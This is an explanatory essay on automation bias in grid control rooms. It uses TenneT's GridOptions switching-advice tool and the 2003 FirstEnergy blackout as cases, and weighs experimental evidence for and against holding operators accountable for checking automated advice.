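# Holding Grid Operators Accountable for Checking Automated Advice

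## Automation bias and accountability in a grid control room

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can affect anyone who works with software that is usually right, including pilots, doctors and power plant staff. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain one's judgements or actions to someone who may evaluate them. Some researchers regard it as a remedy for automation bias, since people who expect to explain a decision may examine the information more carefully before making it. Grid control rooms are a good place to study whether this is true, because operators see the network almost entirely through software, companies have begun to give them tools that recommend what to do, and a mistake can leave a region without power.

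### The operator's work and the GridOptions tool

A transmission company runs the high-voltage lines that carry electricity from large producers to regional networks. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) describes the duties of control-room operators as real-time control, planning and maintenance of the grid. Operators watch line flows and voltages, look ahead to the coming hours and the next day, and step in when a limit is at risk of being breached. They follow a rule called N-1 security, which requires that the loss of any single line, transformer or other element not overload the rest. Much of the physical work happens outside the control room. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes operators who give switching directions by telephone and arrange each plan with colleagues in the room, in substations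 and at other companies.

Congestion, which occurs when more power would flow through a line than it can safely carry, takes up a growing part of this work. The company can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or it can reroute the power. Inside a substation, lines meet at conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler regroups the lines and shifts the flows at almost no cost. Choosing what to switch is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. According to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), operators mostly explored such solutions by hand, relying on experience, and then checked their decision in a simulation tool.

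An advisory tool is software that recommends an action or reports a condition and leaves the decision to the operator. Some of the automation now in control rooms does not fit this definition. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, has an AI tool that selects and activates balancing energy fully automatically while the operators keep an overview.

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, built an advisory tool for congestion called GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. The software takes in the grid model and the power forecasts on the evening before the day being planned and runs for about an hour. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the line loadings for every permitted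 arrangement of the substations at every hour. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches, combines them into plans for the whole day, and selects about 20 to 30 plans that differ in the substations they involve and in how they balance line loading against the amount of switching. TenneT's regular simulator then recalculates the selected plans in full.

The operator sees a table with the highest line loading in each hour under each plan, both with everything in service and after the worst single failure. The table also gives the number of substations to switch and the number of couplers left open. The default plan, with every coupler closed, appears alongside the proposals, and operators prefer it whenever it is feasible. They can also view the loading of individual lines and a drawing of each switching step. Operators make the final choice, and they may have information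 that the software lacked when it ran. Good advice can reduce line congestion considerably. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits GridOptions with showing that even simple switching plans could cut it by 10 to 20%.

### What an operator can check the advice against

Verification means checking an advisory tool's output against independent information before acting. GridOptions displays a full recalculation that can expose errors in its fast approximation, but this is not an independent check because both use the same grid model and forecasts. A bad wind forecast would distort both. Operators can check the advice better against information from outside the tool, such as live measurements, a newer forecast, the maintenance schedule, or a call to a substation or neighbouring company. They can also run a fresh security study. TenneT's control-room teams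 run such studies continuously, and IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform has made standard security processes at least ten times faster.

Line loadings alone do not show whether a plan is secure. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) note that a plan with no overloads in the simplified calculation used by a related TenneT planning method may still fail on voltage margins, stability after a disturbance, or the settings of protective equipment. GridOptions' full recalculation reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. When Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) assessed the tool in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, it also lacked measures of its own uncertainty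 and reliability. An operator comparing two plans therefore could not tell from the table which would better survive a forecast error.

In think-aloud sessions in TenneT's control room, Koster and colleagues found that forecasts become more certain as the moment of operation approaches, but time pressure also rises. Operators have the most time to check a plan the evening before, when the information they could check it against is least certain.

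An operator who has checked a tool's recommendation may still override it, meaning decide not to follow it. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a tool when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Neither frequent agreement nor frequent overriding is good in itself. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that GridOptions helps operators calibrate their reliance by giving evidence for and against a range of plans, whereas other tools offer one recommendation to accept or reject.

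That argument still needs to be tested. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, studied all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. The operators found it easy to use and reported moderate trust in AI tools, but the evaluation included no case in which the advice was poor. The researchers also recorded three of the eight using the tool and divided their work into twenty steps, from opening it to viewing the switching actions. None of the steps involved consulting a source outside GridOptions. The sessions were usability tests, so they do not establish what the operators do on a shift, when a wrong plan has consequences.

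### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, such as overlooking an overload outside the nine substations because the GridOptions table shows no warning colour. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice even though better information contradicts it, such as adopting a plan that relies on a line that live measurements show to be out of service.

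The standard demonstration of automation bias is a flight-task experiment that psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago ran with NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and how to respond to them, while the other half had only the gauges and the map.

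Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six, so it was 94% reliable in each respect. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. A miss means the student did nothing, because any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

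Students made errors at a higher rate when the aid gave wrong directives. On average, aided students followed 3.92 of the six, although a reading that contradicted each directive was available on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. These figures have no unaided baseline, because students working without the aid would have had no directives to follow.

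The students' sense of who was in charge of the task helps explain the result. Excessive trust in the aid does not, because on average they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82%. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had behaved rather than why.

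Despite these errors, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 that it mishandled. These totals weight every event equally, but on a grid one missed line failure may matter more than a dozen routine readings handled well. Still, these students would have given fewer correct responses overall if a remedy had made them ignore the aid. They were also novices earning course credit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained operators.

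### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

Trained operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, made an omission error on 14 August 2003, the day a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Their software aid was much simpler than GridOptions. It sounded an alarm and changed the display when equipment failed or a measurement crossed a limit. Operators depend on such alarms to direct their attention because no one can watch every reading on a grid at once.

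The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The company had no separate alarm to alert operators to the failure. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements, and operators could have found the trouble by paging through their displays if they had known they needed to. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected.

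At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP telephoned FirstEnergy about a line the two companies shared, which had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this, and they discussed it and let the matter drop. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment on site. The FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because no trouble or alarms were showing. From about 15:35, power-plant staff and another FirstEnergy control centre reported voltage spikes and possible line failures. An operator suggested that it must be "somebody else's problem". No operator told the company's computer staff that something was badly wrong with the system until 15:42.

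The students in the flight task merely failed to look, but FirstEnergy's operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence against reports from people who had seen the failures themselves. The operators also had a harder task. Nobody warned them that afternoon that their alarms might not be working, although the alarm function had failed in other ways before. The computer staff knew from 14:41 that servers were failing but did not tell the control room. For part of the time, a screen took up to 59 seconds to refresh, and the room had no wall map of the network that might have made an outage easier to notice.

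*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, described the operators as "complicit" because they had not recognised the failure during more than 90 minutes without new alarms. Whether this is fair depends on what operators are accountable for.

### Accountability, responsibility and punishment

Responsibility is the duty that comes with a post. The Task Force notes that NERC policy gave FirstEnergy's operators both the authority and the responsibility to disconnect customers if necessary to keep the grid secure. They had that duty all afternoon, whether or not anyone would ever ask about it. Accountability means that someone else can ask for an explanation and judge it. Punishment is a penalty that may or may not follow a full account, and a company can also discipline someone without hearing one.

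Accountability is an expectation, so it can affect a decision only if it exists beforehand. Investigators of the 2003 blackout interviewed staff and studied telephone transcripts, but their questions could have changed how an operator handled AEP's call only if that operator had expected them.

What the other person judges also matters. Process accountability means being evaluated on how a decision was reached, and outcome accountability means being evaluated on how it turned out. An operator might compare a GridOptions plan with the latest forecast and find it sound, then see the wind drop and a line overload. That operator would be rated well on process but badly on outcome. The ratings would be reversed for a colleague who accepted the first plan in the table without reading it and was lucky.

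### Logging, justifying and reviewing

Companies can ask operators to account for their actions in several ways, which differ in the work involved and the chance of catching an error.

The oldest practice is keeping an operator log, a dated record of events, instructions and actions during a control-room shift. Grid rules prescribe some of its contents. An entry might record when an operator adopted a GridOptions plan and which substations were involved, but it need not include the reason or whether the operator checked anything. The time can also be uncertain. One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 14:14 on the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it afterwards. Even if the operator wrote it at 14:14, investigators found no sign that the operator mentioned the problem to colleagues, supervisors or computer staff.

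A justification requirement is a rule that an operator must state reasons for accepting or overriding advice. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed switching arrangements, asked whether they would carry them out "and if not why", and turned the answers into constraints for the software. They asked for reasons only when operators refused. A requirement aimed at commission errors would also have to ask for reasons when operators accept advice, because that is when those errors occur. Having to write down reasons before acting may change an operator's decision, but it takes time, and the operator may have little. A requirement triggered by advice would have had no effect at FirstEnergy, because the aid there gave no advice.

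A post-event review is a structured examination of what people saw, decided and did during an event or exercise. It comes too late to change the decision, but reviewers can use the log, telephone recordings and several people's memories, and they can examine an alarm that never sounded. The review works only if the people involved speak openly, so many organisations pair it with a just culture, a policy that separates honest error from recklessness and lets people report mistakes safely.

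People disagree about how much accountability to demand of operators. Advocates cite experiments that vary whether people expect to explain themselves, and argue that operators who must answer for how they decide will check an advisory tool more and follow it more selectively. Opponents of imposing accountability reply that professionals already hold themselves to account, and that compulsory explanations add workload and fear of blame without improving checking. Advocates of shared review argue that operators learn most by examining events together afterwards, with protection for honest error, and that they will check better because of what they learn.

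## The case for accountability: people who must explain themselves check more

In the flight task, Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives even though they already underrated the aid, so more warnings would probably not have helped much. Advocates of accountability argue that the students lacked a reason to check the gauges every time, and that people have one when they know somebody will ask how they reached a decision.

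If this is right, holding operators accountable is a practical remedy, because a company can do it without changing any software or knowing in advance where a tool will go wrong. It also addresses the attitude that went with the most errors in that experiment, students' feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility. An operator who expects to explain why they adopted a GridOptions plan needs a reason beyond the tool having recommended it.

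### How an expected question changes a judgement

People often settle on the first answer that seems good enough, because careful analysis takes effort. An advisory tool makes settling easier by supplying the answer. In *Accountability*, the psychologist Tetlock (1985) argued that research on such shortcuts had virtually ignored the social and organisational setting in which people make decisions. Outside the laboratory, someone can usually ask people to explain their decisions, and they prepare for that.

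When people have to explain a decision to someone whose views they know, the easiest preparation is to agree. If they don't know the person's views, they have to work out what objections a well-informed person might raise. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, call this "preemptive self-criticism". Suppose an operator choosing tomorrow's switching plan expects a colleague to ask how they chose it. The operator now has a reason to open the latest wind forecast as well as the GridOptions table, to think about how the preferred plan might fail, and to keep comparing plans after finding one that shows no overloads.

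Tetlock and his co-authors tested the idea on 325 people, who gave their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group believed their answers were confidential. The others expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some of them knew nothing about the other participant's views, while others had learned that the person was consistently liberal or conservative. Participants also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, before or after committing to an opinion.

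The researchers scored these notes for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A note that called capital punishment barbaric and considered nothing else scored 1. A note that mentioned both the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person, but did not connect them, scored 3. To score 5, a note had to say how the considerations relate to each other, for example by supporting the death penalty only where guilt is beyond doubt.

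Tetlock and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that accountable people showed the most complex thinking when they did not know their listener's views and had not yet taken a position. People who knew their listener's views moved towards them, and people who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it. These results support a particular form of accountability, in which people expect questions before they decide and cannot guess the preferred answer.

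### First impressions, character and overconfidence

More complex thinking is useful only if it leads to better judgements. Tetlock tested whether it does in three experiments, each on a bias that psychologists had already documented.

*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) studied the primacy effect, the tendency to give early information more weight than later information. Participants judged a murder defendant's guilt after reading the same evidence, but some read the incriminating items first and others read the exonerating items first. Those who did not expect to justify their judgement leaned towards the side they had read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), summarising the experiment in *Accountability*, note that the participants who expected to justify their judgement also remembered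 the evidence better.

FirstEnergy's operators faced a similar problem in 2003, when silent alarms gave them a first impression that later telephone calls did not change. They needed to take late, contradictory evidence more seriously, and an experiment on murder evidence showed that expecting to explain a decision can make people do this. The experiment does not establish that the operators would have treated AEP's second call differently if they had expected to explain how they handled it.

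The second experiment, reported in *Accountability: A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985), examined the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Participants read an essay for or against affirmative action. The experimenter told some of them that the writer had chosen the position and others that it was assigned. Participants who did not expect to justify their impressions attributed the essay's opinions to the writer even when they knew the position was assigned, although an assigned essay reveals little about what its writer believes. Participants who expected from the start to justify their impressions made much more allowance for the assignment.

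This example is further from a control room than the murder case, but an operator could make a similar mistake. The reader sees a vivid essay and has to remember that someone assigned it. Similarly, the operator sees a switching plan in full detail on the screen but has to remember to consider the age of the forecast behind it.

The third experiment is the most relevant to calibrated reliance because it measured both accuracy and confidence. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire. Participants then predicted the same people's answers to another 16 items and stated how confident they were. One group believed their responses were anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the test-takers' answers that they would have to justify their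 predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing the answers.

The group that knew beforehand formed more complex impressions of the test-takers and predicted their answers more accurately than either of the other groups. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. According to Tetlock and Boettger, their more complex thinking statistically accounted for both improvements. People who know how far to trust their own predictions can better decide when to trust a tool's prediction over their own.

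A later study, Ruscio (2000), casts some doubt on the gain in accuracy. Among 112 people making clinical predictions, accountability improved the fit between confidence and accuracy under certain task conditions but was unrelated to accuracy itself. The two experiments agree more on confidence than on accuracy. Better-judged confidence would still help a grid operator if it prompted a call to a substation or a fresh security study, but it would help less if the operator had no way to get better information.

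### Better thinking or safer answers

Accountability could produce much of this without improving anyone's thinking. People who expect questions may avoid saying anything bold, and someone who moves every answer towards the middle of the scale will seem less overconfident and less ready to judge a stranger's character. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) explored a related possibility in *Judgeability Concerns*, which considers whether people feel they have adequate grounds for judging someone at all. In three studies of the essay task, they varied accountability and whether the available information was applicable to the judgement. An accountable reader might hold back because they feel they lack grounds to judge the writer, without having analysed the essay any more carefully.

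The timing of the announcement in Tetlock's experiments counts against the simplest form of this explanation. In all three, some participants learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. They had as much reason to give a safe answer as those who had known from the start, but they showed the same biases as people who expected no questions. Accountability reduced bias only when people knew about it while taking in the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they read that evidence.

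Tetlock and Boettger tested the two explanations with 160 undergraduates. In one task, students predicted another student's grades. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis, or further relevant ones, such as whether he found his courses interesting. Accountable students responded more strongly than other students to the additional relevant evidence. If accountability merely made people cautious, they should have given more moderate predictions whatever information they had.

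The accountable students also responded more strongly to the irrelevant details, which made their predictions worse. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability had led students to use more of the information without making them better judges of its usefulness. This supports the claim that people who must explain themselves look at more information, but whether they weigh it properly depends partly on what the information is. The flight task was favourable because the gauges were always right, so anyone who looked at them and believed them would know what to do.

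### Accountability in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, who had worked with Tetlock on the political-opinion experiment, applied the idea to automation. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported a series of studies with two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias.

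The result fits the advocates' case, but it concerns how accountable people felt. A conscientious person may feel more accountable and also check more, without either causing the other. And although a company can announce that it will ask questions, it cannot directly make anyone feel answerable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect.

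To test whether the expectation itself changes behaviour, an experimenter has to decide who receives it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They used the same simulation software as the 1999 experiment and again gave the students an aid that could lead to both omission and commission errors.

The researchers compared students who were not accountable with students who expected to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their response speed, or their tracking of the target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. The more students verified the aid's output, the fewer errors they made. The accountable students did not respond more slowly.

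This is the most important experiment for the advocates because it links expecting to be questioned with more checking, and more checking with fewer errors. The second link is weaker because, although the experimenters decided which students were accountable, the students chose how much to verify, and those who verified most may have been more careful in other ways too. Even so, the results fit the idea that accountability works by making people check.

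The finding on speed answers the worry that accountability slows people down, but only for tasks of this kind. A student could check a directive by looking at another part of the screen, whereas an operator who wants to check a switching plan may have to run a security study or wait for someone at a substation to answer the phone. Accountability could hardly remove that delay, so the gain in accuracy would have to justify it.

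### Why accountability for speed or tracking did not help

The students who were accountable for speed or for tracking did not avoid the aid's errors as well as the others did, though they also expected to answer for their conduct. If accountability worked by making people generally more alert or more eager to please the experimenter, these students should have made fewer errors too. They seem to have directed their effort toward what they expected to answer for.

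The layout of the task makes this plausible. Skitka describes tracking as the part that needed the most constant attention, because the target never stopped moving. The gauges, the map and the tracking display were each in a different quarter of the screen, so a student who wanted to track well had good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. A student who wanted to respond quickly could do so fastest by pressing the button the aid recommended.

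A grid company could produce the same problem without intending to. If supervisors ask operators only how quickly they relieved an overloaded line, operators do well by accepting the first workable plan. They would be fully accountable, but the questions would give them no reason to check the plan. Advocates therefore have to specify what supervisors should ask about, including whether to ask about the decision process or its outcome.

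The 2000 experiment also indicates which errors accountability is likely to reduce. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a failure to take the other information into account and a belief that the aid's judgement was superior. People who expect to be questioned have a direct reason to stay alert and look at the other information. It is less clear that expecting questions would change the mind of someone who has seen the contradictory reading but still trusts the computer more. That person might even feel safe explaining that they followed the system.

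### Unreliable aids and automated partners

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) later gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task in which they identified targets with an automated aid. The aid was 60% reliable for some students and 80% reliable for others, and some students in each group were held accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors overall, but accountability eliminated this difference.

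A person who followed both aids without question would be wrong about 40% of the time with the worse aid and 20% with the better one, so students who relied on the aids too much would be expected to make more errors with the worse one. Among accountable students this difference disappeared, which suggests that they did more of the searching themselves when the aid was poor. Shah and Bliss interpret the change as an improvement, with accountability offsetting the harm from the unreliable aid, though the difference could also have disappeared because students did worse with the better aid.

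In the flight task, the aid was so seldom wrong that checking was only occasionally useful. The students, by contrast, had a seriously flawed aid, and accountability appears to have protected them from many of its flaws. But an aid that is wrong in two cases out of five gives its users frequent reminders to be careful. Operators are unlikely to keep using a tool that poor. They are more likely to have trouble with software that has worked for months, as FirstEnergy's alarms had on most days.

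In the flight experiments and the combat task, the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, pointed out that this could have produced some of the effect, since people tend to comply with authority whether or not they expect to explain themselves. Supervisors do not stand beside operators all day, so accountability would be of little use if it depended on their presence.

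Wilkins tested this with a computer game about running a hospital. Each player treated patients in one hospital while an automated agent ran another. Treating a patient required a room, a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and staff were limited. Players could lend staff to the agent, which returned favours roughly in proportion to what it received. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, and they switched every four minutes. The main game lasted 16 minutes.

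Wilkins analysed the results of 40 players. Half had read in the training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half believed that the computer was recording nothing, because the experimenter had told them that a hard drive had failed and had left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story convincing. The experimenter also pretended to be an assistant who knew little about the study, so as not to seem in charge.

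Players who expected an interview lent the agent 13.9 members of staff on average, compared with 9.25 in the other group. The agent treated about 58 patients when its partner was accountable and 53 otherwise. Accountable players treated fewer patients than the other players, 79.6 compared with 82.6. Together, player and agent treated 137.6 patients in the accountable group and 135.8 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), a journal article with the same design and number of players, adds that accountable players took longer over their decisions.

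An expected interview can therefore change how people work with an automated partner even when no figure of authority is watching. The accountable players were more generous, perhaps because generosity is easy to defend in an interview, but the two hospitals together did not treat significantly more patients, so it is unclear whether the players worked better. The game also offered no advice to check, so the experiment could not test whether accountability affects omission or commission errors. The evidence on verification has to come from the flight studies.

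Another weakness of the comparison is that the two groups differed both in whether they expected an interview and in whether they thought the computer was recording what they did. Either could have affected how they played. A grid control room always has a record, since operators keep logs and companies can recover telephone conversations. A grid company would therefore learn more from comparing operators who know the record exists with operators who also expect someone to ask them about it.

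Wilkins also asked players how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The accountable players averaged 5.55 and the others 5.95, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction from what Wilkins had predicted. The prospect of a real interview may have made the accountable players notice gaps in their reasons. Alternatively, one line in a set of training slides may have made little impression, although the difference in lending suggests that it made some. The groups also did not differ significantly in how demanding, effortful or frustrating they found the game, which gives advocates some support against the argument that accountability adds to workload.

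### From students to operators

The experiments give advocates a coherent case. Accountability reduced biases in reading evidence, reduced both kinds of automation error in a simulated cockpit, and offset the harm from a poor aid in a different task. But few researchers have studied accountability and automation together. In a 2019 literature review, Wilkins found two published experiments, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and one by Shah and Bliss. The cockpit studies of the 1990s add to that number, but they come from the same research group as the first.

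Most of the participants were students with little at stake. They had no professional duty to get the task right, and nobody outside the experiment would have asked them about it, so the prospect of an interview may have been a strong incentive. Grid operators already have a duty to keep the network secure, and they know that investigators will question them after a serious failure. Telling them to expect an interview might add much less to the pressure they already feel. Students are also new to the task, so some of their errors may come from habits that training would have corrected anyway.

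A more serious limitation is that the experiments were short. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasting, notes that earlier accountability research had relied largely on single laboratory sessions, in which people had little or no chance to learn and adjust. The flight task took students a little over an hour of flying, and the hospital game took players 16 minutes. Nobody in these experiments had to keep checking for weeks while the aid was repeatedly right.

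An operator would have to do that. Suppose GridOptions gives sound plans on almost every evening of the year. An operator who checks each one carefully will nearly always find that the check was unnecessary, and will learn from experience that skipping it does no harm. Despite this experience, the expectation of being questioned may keep the operator checking if colleagues ask searching questions from time to time. But once the operator has learned which answers satisfy them, the questioning may become a formality.

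## The case against imposed accountability: professionals, workload and blame

Grid operators have more in common with airline pilots than with undergraduates, because operators and pilots both work under standing rules and use automation every day. Opponents of imposed accountability therefore give most weight to an experiment in which telling pilots they would have to explain themselves made no significant difference.

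### Airline pilots in a simulator

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published the experiment in 1998. Airline pilots who were accustomed to cockpits with computer displays flew scenarios in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a pilot's work. The scenarios allowed for both omission and commission errors.

*Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the experimenters made some pilots accountable and others not. They told the accountable pilots that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automated flight systems, collect data on their performance, and interview them afterwards, when the pilots would have to justify their performance and strategies. They told the other pilots that the study concerned the pilot's role in heavily automated cockpits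 and that the data-collection computer had broken down, and did not mention an interview. To make the breakdown believable, they switched off the monitors at the observation station while these pilots were in the room and pointed the video camera away from them.

The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. The experimenters then looked at the pilots' answers to a debriefing questionnaire. Pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer omission errors.

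Pilots who felt more accountable checked better, but when experimenters told pilots to expect an interview, their checking did not improve. Opponents of imposed accountability conclude that the sense of accountability has to come from the pilot.

The second finding cannot support that much because, as in the earlier cockpit studies, conscientiousness could explain both the feeling of accountability and the checking. So could a good understanding of the automation and where it tends to fail. The checking could also have influenced the reported feeling, since the pilots filled in the questionnaire after flying, and someone who had just caught several faults might well report having felt accountable for catching them. Their memories were not fully reliable either. When they described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but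 that had not been there.

The lack of a difference between the groups can also be interpreted in more than one way. Experiments with airline pilots are usually small because pilots are hard to recruit and simulator time is expensive. An experiment with a dozen people in each group would miss even a large effect, of 0.8 standard deviations, about half the time. A non-significant result in a small experiment is therefore compatible with no effect or with one that would matter a great deal in a cockpit or control room.

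Another possibility is that the pilots who expected no interview still felt accountable. They were professionals flying in front of researchers, and they may have kept their professional habits even though the computer was broken and the camera faced the wall. If so, both groups felt accountable, and the experiment tested only the added effect of expecting an interview. Opponents of imposed accountability favour this explanation, which would apply equally to grid operators.

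However, the questionnaire answers do not fit well with the explanation that all the pilots already felt fully accountable. If they had, their answers would have varied little and could hardly have distinguished those who checked from those who did not. Some pilots evidently felt much less accountable than others. An interview should have helped those pilots, and opponents have to explain why it did not. Either the announcement was too weak to change how they felt, or the experiment was too small to detect the change.

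Professional experience did not protect the pilots either. In the same experiment, those with more experience were more prone to automation bias. Mosier and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Riley in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems after the systems had failed. Long experience with a reliable system gives people good reason to trust it, and they can keep trusting it when it fails. So even if professionals already hold themselves to account, that may not be reassuring, because a person can take full responsibility for a decision and still not look at the reading that contradicts it.

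### A second person, a prompt and an order

A company that wants more checking could try simpler measures than interviews, such as putting a second person in the room, displaying a reminder or ordering operators to verify the advice. Skitka tested all three in the flight task and described the study in her final report to NASA.

Of the study's 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Each crew completed four flights, during which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

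Skitka thought a second person checking might help, but she also knew that people often put less effort into a task when they share it. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that she cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as the same people did working alone.

In the journal version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that pairs were as likely as individuals to make omission and commission errors. Across the whole study, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. A parallel study with professional pilots at NASA Ames also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

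Showing half the crews the word "Verify" beside every directive from the aid also had no effect. The remaining measure was training, which came in three versions. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify every directive, but learned in addition that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

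Students told only that they could verify averaged 3.84 commission errors. Those told that they must verify averaged 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those also taught about the errors averaged 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the versions reduced omission errors.

The second and third groups received the same order to verify, but the third was also given an explanation of the mistake the order was meant to prevent. This comparison is the best experimental evidence for the opponents' view that a rule works better when people understand the reason for it. The evidence applies to wrong advice, which gives a trained person something specific to doubt, but not to events the system misses, when there is no advice to question.

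The study did not test accountability itself, because no student expected to explain anything to anyone. Sharing a task with a co-pilot is different from expecting the co-pilot to ask questions, and the co-pilots had their own sums to do. Both kinds of error fell in the 2000 experiment, which used the same software and in which students expected to answer for their accuracy. Advocates of accountability can fairly say that the prompt and the order failed because nobody was going to ask whether the students had complied.

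Still, the result should worry a grid company that expects to solve the problem by writing "operators must verify all recommendations" into its procedures. Control rooms already have several people in them, and the FirstEnergy operators who discussed AEP's first call with each other in 2003 did not pursue it.

### Attention and time

NERC warned in a November 2024 white paper that forcing extreme attention on operators can backfire. In NERC's view, it can bias their decisions and shift blame to the person at the point of decision, and new duties can take up the time operators need for checking.

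Imposed accountability is difficult partly because people cannot sustain the attention it requires. As Mosier and colleagues note, many studies have found that people become less able to watch for rare and unpredictable events over time, and an apparently reliable system makes this decline worse. Faults in a good advisory tool are rare and unpredictable, so a company cannot make operators able to watch for them through a whole shift just by demanding it.

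Attention to one thing also leaves less for everything else. In an extreme form of this, which human-factors researchers call "attentional tunnelling", a person concentrates on one channel of information and neglects the others. Suppose a company requires its operators to examine every GridOptions plan closely and record what they found. They may study the table of line loadings carefully but give less attention to the live measurements, the telephone and the parts of the network that the tool does not cover. They would then be less likely to follow a bad plan but more likely to miss an overload elsewhere.

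Asking people to think harder can even strengthen the judgement they were supposed to test. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once it is known. Participants had to think of either two or ten other ways a scenario could have ended. Thinking of two reduced the bias, but trying to think of ten made it worse. Apparently, participants who struggled to find alternatives took the difficulty as a sign that there were none.

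The experiment concerned past events, so it applies to an operator's choice only by analogy. But asking operators on a form for a long list of ways a switching plan might fail could have a similar effect. An operator who can think of only three may become more confident in the plan, even if the most important one is missing. A short question, such as what would make the operator change the plan, may do more good than a thorough one.

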